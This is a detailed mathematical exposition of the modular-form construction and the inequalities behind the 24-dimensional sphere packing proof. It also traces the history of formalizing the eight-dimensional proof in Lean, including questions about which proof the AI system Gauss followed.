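z⁻¹² exp(πi|y|²(−1/z)),

so the transform replaces z by −1/z and adds a power of z. Modular forms obey a rule for the same replacement. If we add up Gaussians for all t > 0 and let a suitable modular form determine how much of each to use, the sum is an eigenfunction.

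Cohn told de Laat and Vallentin that he had tried this many years earlier and given up because he saw no way to control the roots. Viazovska created the roots directly by multiplying the sum of Gaussians by sin²(πr²/2), which has a double root at r = √(2k) for every k ≥ 1. The simple argument for the eigenvalue no longer works with this factor, and Cohn thinks the central part of her paper is the conditions under which the product is still an eigenfunction.

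### The modular forms

A modular form of weight k satisfies g(z + 1) = g(z) and g(−1/z) = zᵏg(z). The first equation means that g can be written as a series in powers of q = exp(2πiz), which is small when z lies high above the real axis. An ordinary modular form has no negative powers of q, but a *weakly holomorphic* one may have finitely many, so it can grow as z moves up.

The basic examples are the *Eisenstein series* E₄ and E₆. In E₄ the coefficient of qᵐ is 240 times the sum of the cubes of the divisors of m. For m = 2 this gives 240 × (1 + 8) = 2,160, the number of vectors of squared length 4 in the E8 lattice. E₄ in fact counts the vectors of E8 at every length. In E₆ the coefficient is −504 times the sum of the fifth powers of the divisors. Every modular form is a polynomial in E₄ and E₆. One such polynomial is the *discriminant form*

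Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728 = q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…

No factor in this product is zero in the upper half-plane, so dividing by Δ creates no poles there and only lowers the powers of q. The series E₄³ − 720Δ = 1 + 196,560q² + … counts the vectors of the Leech lattice.

Weight 2 is an exception. The analogous series E₂ has the period 1, but its second rule has an extra term:

E₂(−1/z) = z²E₂(z) − 6iz/π.

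Polynomials in E₂, E₄ and E₆ are *quasimodular forms*, and the highest power of E₂ in such a polynomial is its *depth*. The construction of the first eigenfunction depends on the extra term in E₂'s transformation law.

The second eigenfunction uses *theta functions*. Θ₀₀ is the sum of exp(πin²z) over all integers n. Θ₀₁ has the same terms with alternating signs, and Θ₁₀ has n + ½ in place of n. The construction uses only their fourth powers, which Lee (2024) calls H₂, H₃ and H₄ in *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings*.

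| Function | Weight | First terms |
|---|---|---|
| E₂ | 2 | 1 − 24q − 72q² − 96q³ − … |
| E₄ | 4 | 1 + 240q + 2,160q² + 6,720q³ + … |
| E₆ | 6 | 1 − 504q − 16,632q² − 122,976q³ − … |
| Δ | 12 | q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1,472q⁴ + … |
| H₂ = Θ₁₀⁴ | 2 | 16√q + 64q√q + … |
| H₃ = Θ₀₀⁴ | 2 | 1 + 8√q + 24q + … |
| H₄ = Θ₀₁⁴ | 2 | 1 − 8√q + 24q − … |

Here √q means exp(πiz), so replacing z by z + 1 changes the sign of √q. This exchanges H₃ and H₄ and turns H₂ into −H₂. Replacing z by −1/z and dividing by z² turns H₂ into −H₄, H₄ into −H₂ and H₃ into −H₃. The three functions satisfy Jacobi's identity H₃ = H₂ + H₄. They are modular forms for a smaller group of symmetries, Γ(2), the maps from z to (az + b)/(cz + d) with a and d odd, b and c even, and ad − bc = 1.

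### The eigenfunction a

For the eigenvalue +1, Cohn and colleagues use the quasimodular form

φ = [25E₄⁴ − 49E₄E₆² + 48E₂E₄²E₆ + (25E₆² − 49E₄³)E₂²] / Δ².

Every product in the numerator has weight 16 and Δ² has weight 24, so φ has weight −8. Its depth is 2. The series for φ begins −3,657,830,400q − 314,573,414,400q² − …, so φ approaches zero as the imaginary part of z increases.

Under z → −1/z, each factor E₂ contributes an extra term with 1/z. The numerator is quadratic in E₂, and so

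z⁸φ(−1/z) = φ(z) + φ₁(z)/z + φ₂(z)/z²,

where φ₁ and φ₂ again have period 1. Multiplication by z² gives a quadratic polynomial in z with periodic coefficients:

z¹⁰φ(−1/z) = φ(z)z² + φ₁(z)z + φ₂(z).

For r > 2, the eigenfunction is

a(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫ φ(−1/z) z¹⁰ exp(πir²z) dz,

where z runs up the imaginary axis from 0 to i∞. At z = it the form contributes growth of order exp(4πt), while the Gaussian shrinks like exp(−πr²t). The integral therefore converges only for r > 2.

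The sine factor is a sum of exponentials:

−4 sin²(πr²/2) = exp(πir²) − 2 + exp(−πir²).

Multiplying exp(πir²z) by exp(πir²) or exp(−πir²) shifts z by 1 to the right or left, so the formula for a becomes a combination of three integrals along vertical lines that start at −1, 0 and 1. The integrands have no poles and decay as the imaginary part of z grows. We can therefore use Cauchy's theorem to bend the two outer lines, making all three paths go first to i and then straight up together.

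On the shared part of the path, the three integrands sum to the quadratic polynomial's value at z + 1, plus its value at z − 1, minus twice its value at z. For any polynomial Az² + Bz + C, this combination equals 2A. The periodic coefficients are the same at all three points, so the sum is 2φ(z). The functions φ₁ and φ₂, which grow, cancel, and four integrals remain.

| Piece | Path of z | Factor that multiplies exp(πir²z) |
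|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to i | φ(−1/(z + 1)) (z + 1)¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1 to i | φ(−1/(z − 1)) (z − 1)¹⁰ |
| 3 | 0 to i | −2φ(−1/z) z¹⁰ |
| 4 | i to i∞ | 2φ(z) |

All four integrals converge for every r ≥ 0 because φ is very small when its argument has a large imaginary part, as it does when the variable of integration is near −1, 0 or 1. Their sum extends a to distances where the original integral diverges. This sum is also a Schwartz function, as the linear programming bound requires.

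The eigenvalue follows from a change of variable. The Fourier transform replaces exp(πir²z) in each piece by z⁻¹² exp(πir²(−1/z)). Substituting w = −1/z turns z⁻¹² dz into w¹⁰ dw and the exponential back into exp(πir²w).

The path of piece 1 now runs from 1 to i. Since z + 1 = (w − 1)/w, the factor (z + 1)¹⁰w¹⁰ equals (w − 1)¹⁰. The argument of φ becomes −1 − 1/(w − 1), and we can drop the −1 because φ is periodic. This gives piece 2, and piece 2 becomes piece 1 in the same way. In piece 3, φ(−1/z) becomes φ(w) and the powers of w cancel. The path now runs from i∞ to i, and reversing it changes the factor −2 into 2, which gives piece 4. Piece 4 likewise becomes piece 3. The Fourier transform only permutes the pieces, so â = a.

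### The roots and values of a

The factor sin²(πr²/2) has a double root at √(2k) for every positive integer k and a fourth-order root at 0. But f must equal 1 at r = 0 and have only a single root at r = 2, and it need not vanish at √2. The integral must therefore have poles that cancel the surplus roots.

With z = it, the formula for r > 2 becomes 4i sin²(πr²/2) times the integral of t¹⁰φ(i/t) exp(−πr²t) over all t > 0. Each term in t¹⁰φ(i/t) that grows with t produces a pole.

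| Growing term | Its integral | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| −(864/π²) exp(4πt) | −864/(π³(r² − 4)) | Single root at 2, with a′(2) = −3456i/π |
| (725,760/π) t exp(2πt) | 725,760/(π³(r² − 2)²) | a(√2) = 725,760i/π |
| (113,218,560/π) t | 113,218,560/(π³r⁴) | a(0) = 113,218,560i/π |

Two more terms, −(2,218,752/π²) exp(2πt) and the constant −223,140,096/π², affect the slope at √2 and the coefficient of r² at the origin. The rest of t¹⁰φ(i/t) decays and causes no further poles, so a keeps the double roots of the sine factor at √6, √8 and all later lengths.

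### The eigenfunction b

For the eigenvalue −1, Cohn and colleagues use a modular form of weight −10 for Γ(2):

ψ_I = (2H₄⁷ + 7H₄⁶H₂ + 7H₄⁵H₂²)/Δ² = 2q⁻² − 464q⁻¹ + 172,128 − 3,670,016√q + ….

Two relatives of ψ_I come from the basic symmetries: ψ_T(z) = ψ_I(z + 1) and ψ_S(z) = z¹⁰ψ_I(−1/z). Jacobi's identity implies that ψ_S + ψ_T = ψ_I. For r > 2, the eigenfunction is

b(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) ∫ ψ_I(z) exp(πir²z) dz,

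again with z running from 0 to i∞. The same three vertical lines and the same bends lead to four pieces. The pieces from −1 to i and from 1 to i both have the factor ψ_T, and the piece from 0 to i has −2ψ_I. On the shared path the sum is

ψ_I(z + 1) − 2ψ_I(z) + ψ_I(z − 1) = 2ψ_T(z) − 2ψ_I(z) = −2ψ_S(z).

The leading term of ψ_S is −7,340,032√q, so ψ_S tends to zero toward i∞ and this piece also converges for every r. The identity ψ_S + ψ_T = ψ_I serves the same purpose here as the quadratic polynomial did for a.

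After the Fourier transform and the substitution w = −1/z, the factor w¹⁰ swaps ψ_I and ψ_S and turns ψ_T = ψ_I − ψ_S into −ψ_T. The first two pieces of b swap places and change sign, as do the last two, so b̂ = −b.

The growing terms of ψ_I(it) are 2 exp(4πt), −464 exp(2πt) and the constant 172,128. They give simple poles in r² at 4, 2 and 0, respectively, and each pole lowers the order of the root there without eliminating it. So b still vanishes at 0, √2 and 2, with b′(√2) = 928√2πi and b′(2) = −8πi. It has double roots at √6, √8 and so on.

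### The function f

The auxiliary function is a combination f = αa + βb, so its Fourier transform is f̂ = αa − βb. Two requirements determine the constants. Since b(0) = 0, the condition f(0) = 1 means that α = 1/a(0). And f̂ must have a double root at 2, so the slopes of αa and βb there have to be equal. The ratio β/α is therefore a′(2)/b′(2) = 432/π², and the result is

f(r) = −(πi/113,218,560) a(r) − (i/(262,080π)) b(r).

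The factors i are there because a and b take purely imaginary values. f and f̂ are real.

Both f and f̂ equal 1 at the origin. They have double roots at √(2k) for k > 2 because a and b do. At r = 2, the two parts of f each have slope −1/32,760, so f′(2) = −1/16,380. In f̂ these slopes cancel, which leaves a double root.

The slope of f at its first root, f′(2), can be checked without modular forms. Cohn and Miller had derived it before the formula for f existed, by applying Poisson summation to slightly stretched copies of f. For the Leech lattice and a stretching factor s, this gives Σ f(s|x|) = s⁻²⁴ Σ f̂(|y|/s). Double roots contribute nothing to the derivative at s = 1, so only the 196,560 vectors of length 2 remain on the left, one for each ball touching a given ball in the packing, and only the term at the origin remains on the right. Thus 196,560 × 2 × f′(2) = −24, and f′(2) = −1/16,380.

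At √2, f and f̂ both equal 1/156, but their slopes are −146√2/4095 and −5√2/117, respectively. The values must agree because of the other even unimodular lattices in 24 dimensions. In such a lattice with vectors of length √2, those are the only nonzero vectors at which f and f̂ do not vanish, and by Poisson summation the sum of f over them equals the sum of f̂.

Near the origin, the Taylor series of f begins 1 − (14347/5460)r², and that of f̂ begins 1 − (205/156)r². Cohn and Miller had guessed both fractions from decimals. The r⁴ coefficients do not appear to be rational. They depend on the part of the integral that has no poles, and no simple value is known for that part.

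In 24 dimensions, the values and slopes of f and f̂ at √4, √6, √8 and so on completely determine a radial Schwartz function f. The same five authors proved this theorem later, and *From Sphere Packing to Fourier Interpolation* (Cohn, 2024) explains it. For an exact auxiliary function, all these numbers are zero except f′(2), so f is unique up to a constant factor. Solving the packing problem doesn't require this theorem, but it does require a proof that f and f̂ have the right signs between their roots.

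### Finding φ and ψ_I

The coefficients 25, −49 and 48 look arbitrary, but a short calculation produces them. The authors guessed that Δ²φ would be a quasimodular form of weight 16, depth at most 2 and no negative powers of q. Such forms are combinations

c₁E₄⁴ + c₂E₄E₆² + c₃E₂E₄²E₆ + c₄E₂²E₄³ + c₅E₂²E₆²,

so there are five unknowns. In the week of the discovery the authors found them by matching Cohn and Miller's fractions. Afterwards Cohn and colleagues observed that growth conditions alone are enough, and these conditions can be worked out by hand.

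First, the function a must have a root at 2. If t¹⁰φ(i/t) contained a t exp(4πt) term, that term would create a double pole at 2 and cancel the root. So φ₁ must have no q⁻² term, which gives c₃ = −2(c₄ + c₅).

Second, φ must vanish as z moves up. Since Δ² begins with q², the numerator may not contain 1, q or q². The constant term is c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅, and setting it to zero gives c₁ − c₅ = −(c₂ − c₄). The coefficient of q gives 960(c₁ − c₅) = 768(c₂ − c₄). Both equations can hold only if c₁ = c₅ and c₂ = c₄. With these substitutions, the coefficient of q² leads to

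518,400c₄ + 1,016,064c₅ = 0,

or c₄/c₅ = −49/25. Choosing c₅ = 25 gives the five coefficients in φ.

For ψ_I the authors guessed a numerator of weight 14 for Γ(2). There are eight products of H₂ and H₄ of this weight. Near z = 0, ψ_I must die away, which means that ψ_S may contain only positive powers of √q. The passage from ψ_I to ψ_S exchanges H₄ with H₂, whose series begins with 16√q, and the denominator Δ² begins with q². So every product in ψ_I must contain at least five factors H₄, and only three candidates survive:

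αH₄⁷ + βH₄⁶H₂ + γH₄⁵H₂².

These α and β are unrelated to the constants in f. The identity ψ_S + ψ_T = ψ_I determines β and γ in terms of α. Substituting H₂ + H₄ for H₃ and comparing the coefficients of H₄⁶H₂ on the two sides gives 7α − β = β, and comparing those of H₄⁴H₂³ gives 35α − 15β + 5γ = 0. Hence β = γ = 7α/2, and setting α = 2 gives the coefficients 2, 7 and 7. The other products give no new conditions.

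Numerical data helped the authors find the forms quickly, but the final formulas do not depend on it. A reader who distrusts the search can repeat the calculation on one sheet of paper, or check only that φ and ψ_I have the required properties.

### Comparison with eight dimensions

Viazovska defined φ₀, the eight-dimensional counterpart of φ, as a sum of three weakly holomorphic forms multiplied by powers of E₂, and ψ_I as a sum of fractions with theta functions in the denominators. Both become much simpler when written as polynomials divided by Δ, which also makes the pattern for 24 dimensions easier to see.

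| | 8 dimensions | 24 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Quasimodular form for a | (E₂E₄ − E₆)²/Δ | Five products over Δ² |
| Its weight and depth | 0 and 2 | −8 and 2 |
| Modular form for b | H₄³(2H₄² + 5H₄H₂ + 5H₂²)/(2Δ) | H₄⁵(2H₄² + 7H₄H₂ + 7H₂²)/Δ² |
| Its weight | −2 | −10 |
| Candidate products for the two numerators | 4 and 6 | 5 and 8 |
| Power of z in the integral for a | z² | z¹⁰ |
| Original integrals converge for | r > √2 | r > 2 |
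| Ratio β/α in size | 36/π² | 432/π² |
| Slope of the auxiliary function at its first root | −√2/60 | −1/16,380 |

The dimension n determines the weights and powers. The Fourier transform of the Gaussian contributes z to the power −n/2, which leads to weight 4 − n/2 for the first form, weight 2 − n/2 for the second, and the power n/2 − 2 in the integral. The expansion of the sine factor, the bending of the paths, the cancellation on the shared path and the substitution w = −1/z then carry over unchanged. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) starts from numerators over Δ in eight dimensions and uses the constraints to determine the coefficients, as in the calculation above.

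Δ is squared because the minimum distance in the Leech lattice is larger than in the E₈ lattice. The integral must have a pole at r² = 4 to reduce the sine factor's double root at r = 2 to a single root. That pole requires growth like exp(4πt), and hence a term q⁻². In eight dimensions the first root is at r = √2, so growth like exp(2πt) and a single Δ are enough.

Anyone who copies the eight-dimensional formulas has to watch for two slips. Viazovska gives two integral formulas for b with opposite signs, and her final function is correct with the second. De Laat and Vallentin omit the factor ½ in the modular form for b but keep her constants. Neither slip affects the theorem, and a mathematician can easily fix both, but a proof assistant would reject an argument that used the two signs interchangeably.

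The contour argument is not specific to dimensions 8 and 24, and would also produce eigenfunctions in 16 dimensions. Cohn reports that numerical optimization in 16 dimensions gives a bound with r² of about 3.02526, rather than the 3 one might hope for by analogy with r² = 2 in 8 dimensions and r² = 4 in 24. He told de Laat and Vallentin that he knew of no conceptual reason for the difference.

The longer formula in 24 dimensions also makes the signs harder to prove. The eight-dimensional φ₀ is a square divided by Δ, so it is clearly positive on the imaginary axis, whereas the five products in φ have mixed signs. In eight dimensions, the integral for the Fourier transform converges at every positive distance. In 24 dimensions, it converges only beyond √2 because of the growth of order t exp(2πt), which gives f and f̂ their value at √2, so the interval from 0 to √2 needs its own inequality.

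## The three inequalities that complete the 24-dimensional proof

The auxiliary function f has the required roots, but it must also be zero or negative beyond distance 2, and f̂ must never be negative. Cohn and colleagues reduced these two conditions to three inequalities between the modular forms φ and ψ_S, which they proved with the help of a computer. Viazovska's eight-dimensional proof needed only two inequalities.

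### From f to modular forms

For r > 2, the eigenfunctions a and b are both sin²(πr²/2) times an integral over t > 0. Combining them gives

f(r) = sin²(πr²/2) ∫ A(t) exp(−πr²t) dt,

where

A(t) = (π/28,304,640) t¹⁰ [φ(i/t) + (432/π²) ψ_S(i/t)].

The squared sine is never negative and the exponential is always positive, so f(r) ≤ 0 for all r > 2 if A(t) ≤ 0 for all t. The function f̂ differs from f only in the sign of the part that comes from b. It therefore has the same formula with A replaced by

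B(t) = (π/28,304,640) t¹⁰ [φ(i/t) − (432/π²) ψ_S(i/t)],

and f̂(r) ≥ 0 wherever the integral converges, provided that B(t) ≥ 0. Since i/t runs through the whole positive imaginary axis, both conditions concern the values of φ and ψ_S on that axis, where they are real.

The sign of ψ_S is easy to find. In the formula

ψ_S = −H₂⁵(2H₂² + 7H₂H₄ + 7H₄²)/Δ²

the functions H₂, H₄ and Δ are all positive on the axis, so ψ_S is negative. To show that A ≤ 0, it is therefore enough to show that φ is negative too. The condition B ≥ 0 then means that the absolute value of φ is at most 432/π², or about 43.8, times that of ψ_S.

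If A is never positive and is negative somewhere, the integral for f is strictly negative for every r > 2. So for r > 2, f vanishes only where the sine does, at √6, √8 and so on. Cohn and Elkies needed this extra condition to show that the Leech lattice is the only optimal periodic packing.

### The interval from 0 to √2

The formula for f needs r > 2 because A grows like exp(4πt), as the integrands of a and b do. In B, the exp(4πt) terms from φ and ψ_S cancel, leaving

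B(t) = (1/39) t exp(2πt) − (10/117π) exp(2πt) + terms that grow no faster than t.

The formula for f̂ therefore holds for all r > √2. It cannot hold at r = √2, because the sine factor is zero there but f̂(√2) = 1/156.

For smaller r, Cohn and colleagues separated the two growing terms from the rest of B, starting at t = 1. When r > √2, the integral of these terms times exp(−πr²t) from 1 to infinity is

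exp(π(2 − r²)) × [3 + (10 − 3π)(2 − r²)] / (117π²(2 − r²)²).

For r < √2 this integral diverges, but the expression is still defined, and by analytic continuation its product with the squared sine gives the correct contribution to f̂. The expression is positive because 10 > 3π and r² < 2.

Two integrals remain. The integral of B(t) exp(−πr²t) from 0 to 1 is not negative, because B ≥ 0. The other runs from 1 to infinity and contains B minus its two growing terms. It converges for every r > 0, and it is not negative if

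B(t) ≥ (1/39) t exp(2πt) − (10/117π) exp(2πt) for all t ≥ 1.

This lower bound on B is the additional inequality in 24 dimensions. Together with B ≥ 0, it shows that f̂ is nonnegative between 0 and √2.

### Fifty terms and an error bound

In the appendix to their paper, Cohn and colleagues proved each inequality by replacing the modular forms with polynomials and bounding the error. They considered the inequalities fairly easy to prove because equality never occurs. To prove φ < 0, they started with t ≥ 1, where q = exp(−2πt) is less than 1/535 and powers of q shrink quickly.

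They first multiplied φ by Δ². This does not change its sign, and it leaves only the numerator, whose coefficients grow slowly enough to bound by hand. In E₂, E₄ and E₆ the coefficients of qⁿ are at most 24(n + 1)², 240(n + 1)⁴ and 504(n + 1)⁶ in absolute value. When two series are multiplied, each coefficient of the product is a sum of n + 1 terms, so the exponents of n + 1 in the two bounds add up and increase by one. Applying this rule to the five products in the numerator shows that the coefficient of qⁿ is at most

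513,200,655,360 (n + 1)²⁰.

More than three quarters of the constant comes from the product E₂²E₄³, which contributes 49 × 24² × 240³.

With this bound, all the terms from q⁵⁰ onwards add up to at most 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶. The estimate is generous, since the same calculation would allow 10⁻⁷⁴ in place of 10⁻⁵⁰. If σ is the polynomial formed by the first fifty terms, from q⁰ to q⁴⁹, then

Δ²φ ≤ σ + 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶.

The polynomial on the right begins with −3,657,830,400q³, so it is negative when q is very small. If it never changes sign between 0 and 1/535, then φ(it) < 0 for all t ≥ 1.

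When t is close to 0, q is close to 1 and fifty terms are not enough. Cohn and colleagues therefore replaced t by 1/t and used the transformation law of φ, which on the imaginary axis reads

t¹⁰φ(i/t) = t²φ(it) − itφ₁(it) − φ₂(it).

They had to show that the right side is negative for t ≥ 1. After multiplication by Δ² it still contains factors of t and π, so it is not yet a polynomial in q with rational coefficients. They replaced π by 3.1415926535 or 3.1415926536, and t by 1 or 1/(23√q), choosing for each term the value that makes the inequality harder to satisfy. The upper bound 1/(23√q) on t holds because t exp(−πt) ≤ exp(−π) < 1/23. This gives a polynomial in √q with rational coefficients, whose sign must stay the same for √q between 0 and 1/23.

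The same method proves B ≥ 0. After the substitution t → 1/t, the leading terms from φ₂ and ψ_I are both (864/π²)q⁻², and they cancel. The proof must cancel them before rounding π, because rounding them in opposite directions would leave a small constant with the wrong sign. The method also handles the lower bound on B, since exp(2πt) is 1/q, and this bound needs only the range t ≥ 1.

### Sturm's theorem

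The remaining step is to show that certain polynomials have no roots in certain intervals. Sturm's theorem can establish this because it gives the exact number of distinct roots in an interval. Calculating the polynomials' values at many points would not be enough, because two roots could lie between neighbouring points.

For a polynomial p, the method builds a list that starts with p₀ = p and its derivative p₁ = p′. The next polynomial, p₂, is the remainder from dividing p₀ by p₁, with its sign reversed. p₁ and p₂ give p₃ in the same way, and the list ends when a division leaves no remainder. At any point x, the method counts how often the sign changes from one polynomial's value to the next, ignoring zeros. If a < b and neither is a root of p, the number of distinct roots between them is the count at a minus the count at b.

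For p = x³ − 3x + 1, the derivative is p′ = 3x² − 3. Dividing p by p′ leaves the remainder −2x + 1, so p₂ = 2x − 1. Dividing p′ by p₂ leaves the remainder −9/4, so p₃ = 9/4.

| | x = 0 | x = ¼ | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ = x³ − 3x + 1 | 1 | 17/64 | 3 |
| p₁ = 3x² − 3 | −3 | −45/16 | 9 |
| p₂ = 2x − 1 | −1 | −½ | 3 |
| p₃ = 9/4 | 9/4 | 9/4 | 9/4 |
| Sign changes | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The counts at 0 and ¼ are equal, so p has no root between them. Since p(0) = 1, p is positive on the whole interval. Between ¼ and 2 the count falls by two, so p has two roots there, at about 0.35 and 1.53.

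The count falls by one whenever x passes a simple root of p from left to right, because p and p′ have opposite signs just before the root and the same sign just after it. A root of a later polynomial in the list does not affect the count, because the two polynomials next to it in the list have opposite signs at that point.

If p has rational coefficients and the endpoints are rational, every step is exact arithmetic with fractions. This is why Cohn and colleagues removed π from the coefficients. They ran the calculations in PARI/GP, a free computer algebra system, and published the code with the paper. For her eight-dimensional proof, Viazovska had used interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it.

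### Lee's algebraic proof

In 2024 Lee proved all the inequalities in dimensions 8 and 24 without truncating any series. The proof uses the numerators F = −Δ²φ and G = −Δ²ψ_S. On the imaginary axis, φ < 0 means F > 0. G is positive there, so the strict form of B ≥ 0 means F/G < 432/π².

The main tool is a modified derivative. Write F′ for q dF/dq, which multiplies the coefficient of qⁿ by n. The *Serre derivative* is

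∂ₖF = F′ − (k/12)E₂F.

The derivatives of E₂, E₄ and E₆ are polynomials in these three series, so the Serre derivative of any polynomial in them is also one. Lee used the Serre derivative to prove that a function is positive. Suppose that ∂ₖF is positive on the imaginary axis and that F(it) is positive for large t. Since Δ′ = E₂Δ, the quotient F(it)/Δ(it)^(k/12) decreases as t grows. The quotient is positive for large t, so both it and F(it) are positive for all t > 0.

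For F > 0, Lee found the identity ∂₁₄F = 6,706,022,400 XY, where

X = (E₂E₄ − E₆)/720 = q + 18q² + 84q³ + …,

Y = (5E₄³ + 7E₆² − 12E₂E₄E₆)/3,991,680 = q² + 56q³ + 1,002q⁴ + ….

The coefficient of qⁿ in X is n times the sum of the cubes of the divisors of n. The derivative of Y is 2XZ, where the coefficient of qⁿ in Z is n times the sum of the fifth powers of the divisors of n. X and Z have no negative coefficients, so Y′ has none, and therefore neither does Y. On the imaginary axis q is positive, so XY is positive, and hence so is ∂₁₄F. The series for F begins with 3,657,830,400q³, so F is positive for large t and therefore everywhere. This argument replaces the fifty-term calculation for φ.

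For B, Lee showed that F/G decreases as t grows and tends to 432/π² as t approaches 0. The limit follows from the transformation laws. As t grows, F(i/t)/t¹⁴ tends to (36/π²)(49 − 25) and G(i/t)/t¹⁴ tends to 2, so their quotient tends to 432/π².

To show that F/G decreases, we need L = F′G − FG′ to be positive. The terms with E₂ cancel, so L is also (∂₁₄F)G − F(∂₁₄G). Lee then applied the Serre derivative twice to F and G:

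∂₁₆∂₁₄F = (14/9)E₄F + cΔW,

∂₁₆∂₁₄G = (14/9)E₄G.

Here c = 5,486,745,600, and W = q² + 16q³ + … is another series without negative coefficients. When we take the Serre derivative of L, the terms with E₄ cancel and

∂₃₀L = cΔWG,

which is positive. It remains to check L for large t. There F behaves like a multiple of q³ and G like a multiple of q²√q, so L is close to (3 − 5/2)FG, which is positive. Hence L is positive everywhere, and F/G stays below its limit.

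The lower bound on B is harder to prove because it mixes modular forms with t and exp(2πt). Up to t = 10/(3π), its right side is zero or negative, so B ≥ 0 is enough. For larger t, Lee replaced exp(2πt) by the slightly larger 1/Δ(it), and then replaced t by 1/t. The difference between the two sides then starts at 0 and increases with t, which Lee again proved with a Serre derivative. The 2016 proof used π to ten decimal places, but Lee's argument needs only π < 10/3, which follows from the area of a regular octagon drawn around a circle.

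In *Inequalities involving polynomials and quasimodular forms*, Lee (2026) gave another proof that L is positive in 24 dimensions. Lee writes the part of L whose sign is not obvious as a sum of positive functions with positive coefficients. The paper states the resulting inequality backwards, as F > (432/π²)G, but the argument proves the correct version.

### Which proof the formalizers used

In a post about the 2024 paper, Lee suggested that the algebraic proof might be easier to formalize because Lean is geared more toward algebra than analysis. In the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the team formalizing the eight-dimensional theorem recalls choosing Lee's approach because it seemed better suited to formalization. The team's blueprint, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, uses the corresponding F and G for eight dimensions.

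Most steps in Lee's proof are identities between polynomials in a few modular forms, which Lean can check by expanding both sides once the basic rules for derivatives are available. Formalizing the truncation argument would require a bound on infinitely many coefficients, decimal bounds for π, a proof of Sturm's theorem, and exact calculations with high-degree polynomials.

The published accounts do not identify which proof Gauss used in 24 dimensions. Math, Inc. reports that Gauss received only the original paper and searched the literature when necessary, and the company's Auguste Poiroux also told Scientific American that they gave Gauss nothing else. That paper contains the proof that uses Sturm's theorem, but a literature search could have led Gauss to Lee's proof. Gauss had also just completed the eight-dimensional formalization, whose blueprint follows Lee.

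Even in eight dimensions, the blueprint is not enough to determine what the code does. In *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) write that they are still investigating how closely Gauss's code follows the intended proof. In 24 dimensions, reading the code can show which proof it follows. If it follows the 2016 appendix, it must contain the truncated series and a bound on the remaining terms. If it follows Lee, it should contain the Serre derivatives of F and G and a proof that F/G is decreasing.

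## 2024 to January 2026: the eight-dimensional proof is formalized

The eight-dimensional formalization that Gauss completed in January 2026 grew out of a meeting in November 2023. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard had given a talk at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and at the reception he introduced Viazovska, a professor there, to Sidharth Hariharan, an exchange student from Imperial College London. According to the Lean community's history of the project, the meeting gave Hariharan the idea of learning Viazovska's proof from her by writing it in Lean.

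The two started work in late February 2024, and Viazovska announced the project at a workshop in Edinburgh on 31 May. Three others joined soon afterwards. Christopher Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, had already been adding modular forms to Mathlib. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, contributed the algebraic proof of the inequalities. Gareth Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, formalized the basic facts about packings. Later that year Bhavik Mehta of Imperial College began supervising Hariharan's master's thesis on the construction of the auxiliary function.

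The code stayed private until Hariharan had submitted the thesis. Viazovska opened the project to the public on 13 June 2025, in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, and anyone, including an AI company, could then download everything the team had written. In *Announcements*, Hariharan (2025) invited contributions and pointed to the blueprint, the code, its documentation and a dashboard of tasks.

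### Aims and blueprint

Hales had started Flyspeck because referees could not certify his proof, but nobody doubted Viazovska's. *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, 2025) presents the project as a challenge to the formalization community to formalize a result that had won a Fields Medal only a few years earlier. Hariharan and colleagues also wanted to understand the mathematics better, build a library for later work in related areas, and produce a formal proof that people could read, maintain and reuse. A sorry-free proof does not meet these aims on its own, and this later mattered in the dispute over Gauss's code.

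Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint at Buzzard's suggestion, and the others revised it as they formalized. The March 2025 version has eight chapters. The first three define packings, density and the E8 lattice. The next three cover Fourier analysis, the linear programming bound and modular forms, and the last two construct the eigenfunctions and prove the inequalities. The blueprint spells out steps that a paper would omit, such as the proof that enlarging a packing does not change its density. A coloured graph on its website shows the dependencies between steps and marks those that already have a Lean proof.

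*Sphere Packing in Lean* still had some placeholder entries. It had only a note to fill in the proof that periodic packings can come arbitrarily close to the optimal density. The calculation that E8 has one point per unit of volume should follow directly from a determinant, but its author's comment, "Lean hates me", suggests trouble formalizing it.

### Cauchy's theorem for rectangles

The most persistent obstacle was Cauchy's theorem, which concerns *holomorphic* functions, those that have a derivative with respect to a complex variable. The integral of such a function is the same along two paths with the same endpoints if the function is holomorphic on the paths and everywhere between them. Viazovska's proof uses this theorem to obtain the formula with the factor sin²(πr²/2) and to show that a and b are eigenfunctions of the Fourier transform.

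For arbitrary paths, defining the region "between" them requires the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Hales had formalized that theorem in HOL Light in 2007, but Lean had no version of it. When Hariharan met him in March 2025, Hales first asked how the team planned to manage without it. The team could avoid the theorem because the proof uses only a few specific paths, and explicit inequalities can describe the regions between them.

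Mathlib had Cauchy's theorem for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. On paper, the path from −1 to i in the definition of a can have any shape, but Hariharan had to choose one for Lean. He chose the path that goes straight up from −1 to −1 + i and then right to i, and he treated the path from 1 to i in the same way. This turned the four integrals that define a into six.

This choice made it easy to move an infinite vertical line of integration sideways. Hariharan applied the rectangle theorem to a rectangle of height m and let m grow. The functions vanish high above the real axis, so the top side contributes nothing in the limit, and the integrals along the two vertical sides differ only by the integral along the bottom. Tito Sacchi, a student at the University of Pavia, led the work of proving the sine formula for a from this result.

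However, proving that a is an eigenfunction became harder. The Fourier transform leads to the substitution w = −1/z, which turns straight segments into arcs. The segment from −1 to −1 + i becomes the quarter circle from 1 to (1 + i)/2 centred at ½. The segment from −1 + i to i becomes the quarter circle from (1 + i)/2 to i centred at i/2. To complete the proof, one has to show that the integral along these two arcs equals the integral along the straight segments from 1 to 1 + i and from 1 + i to i.

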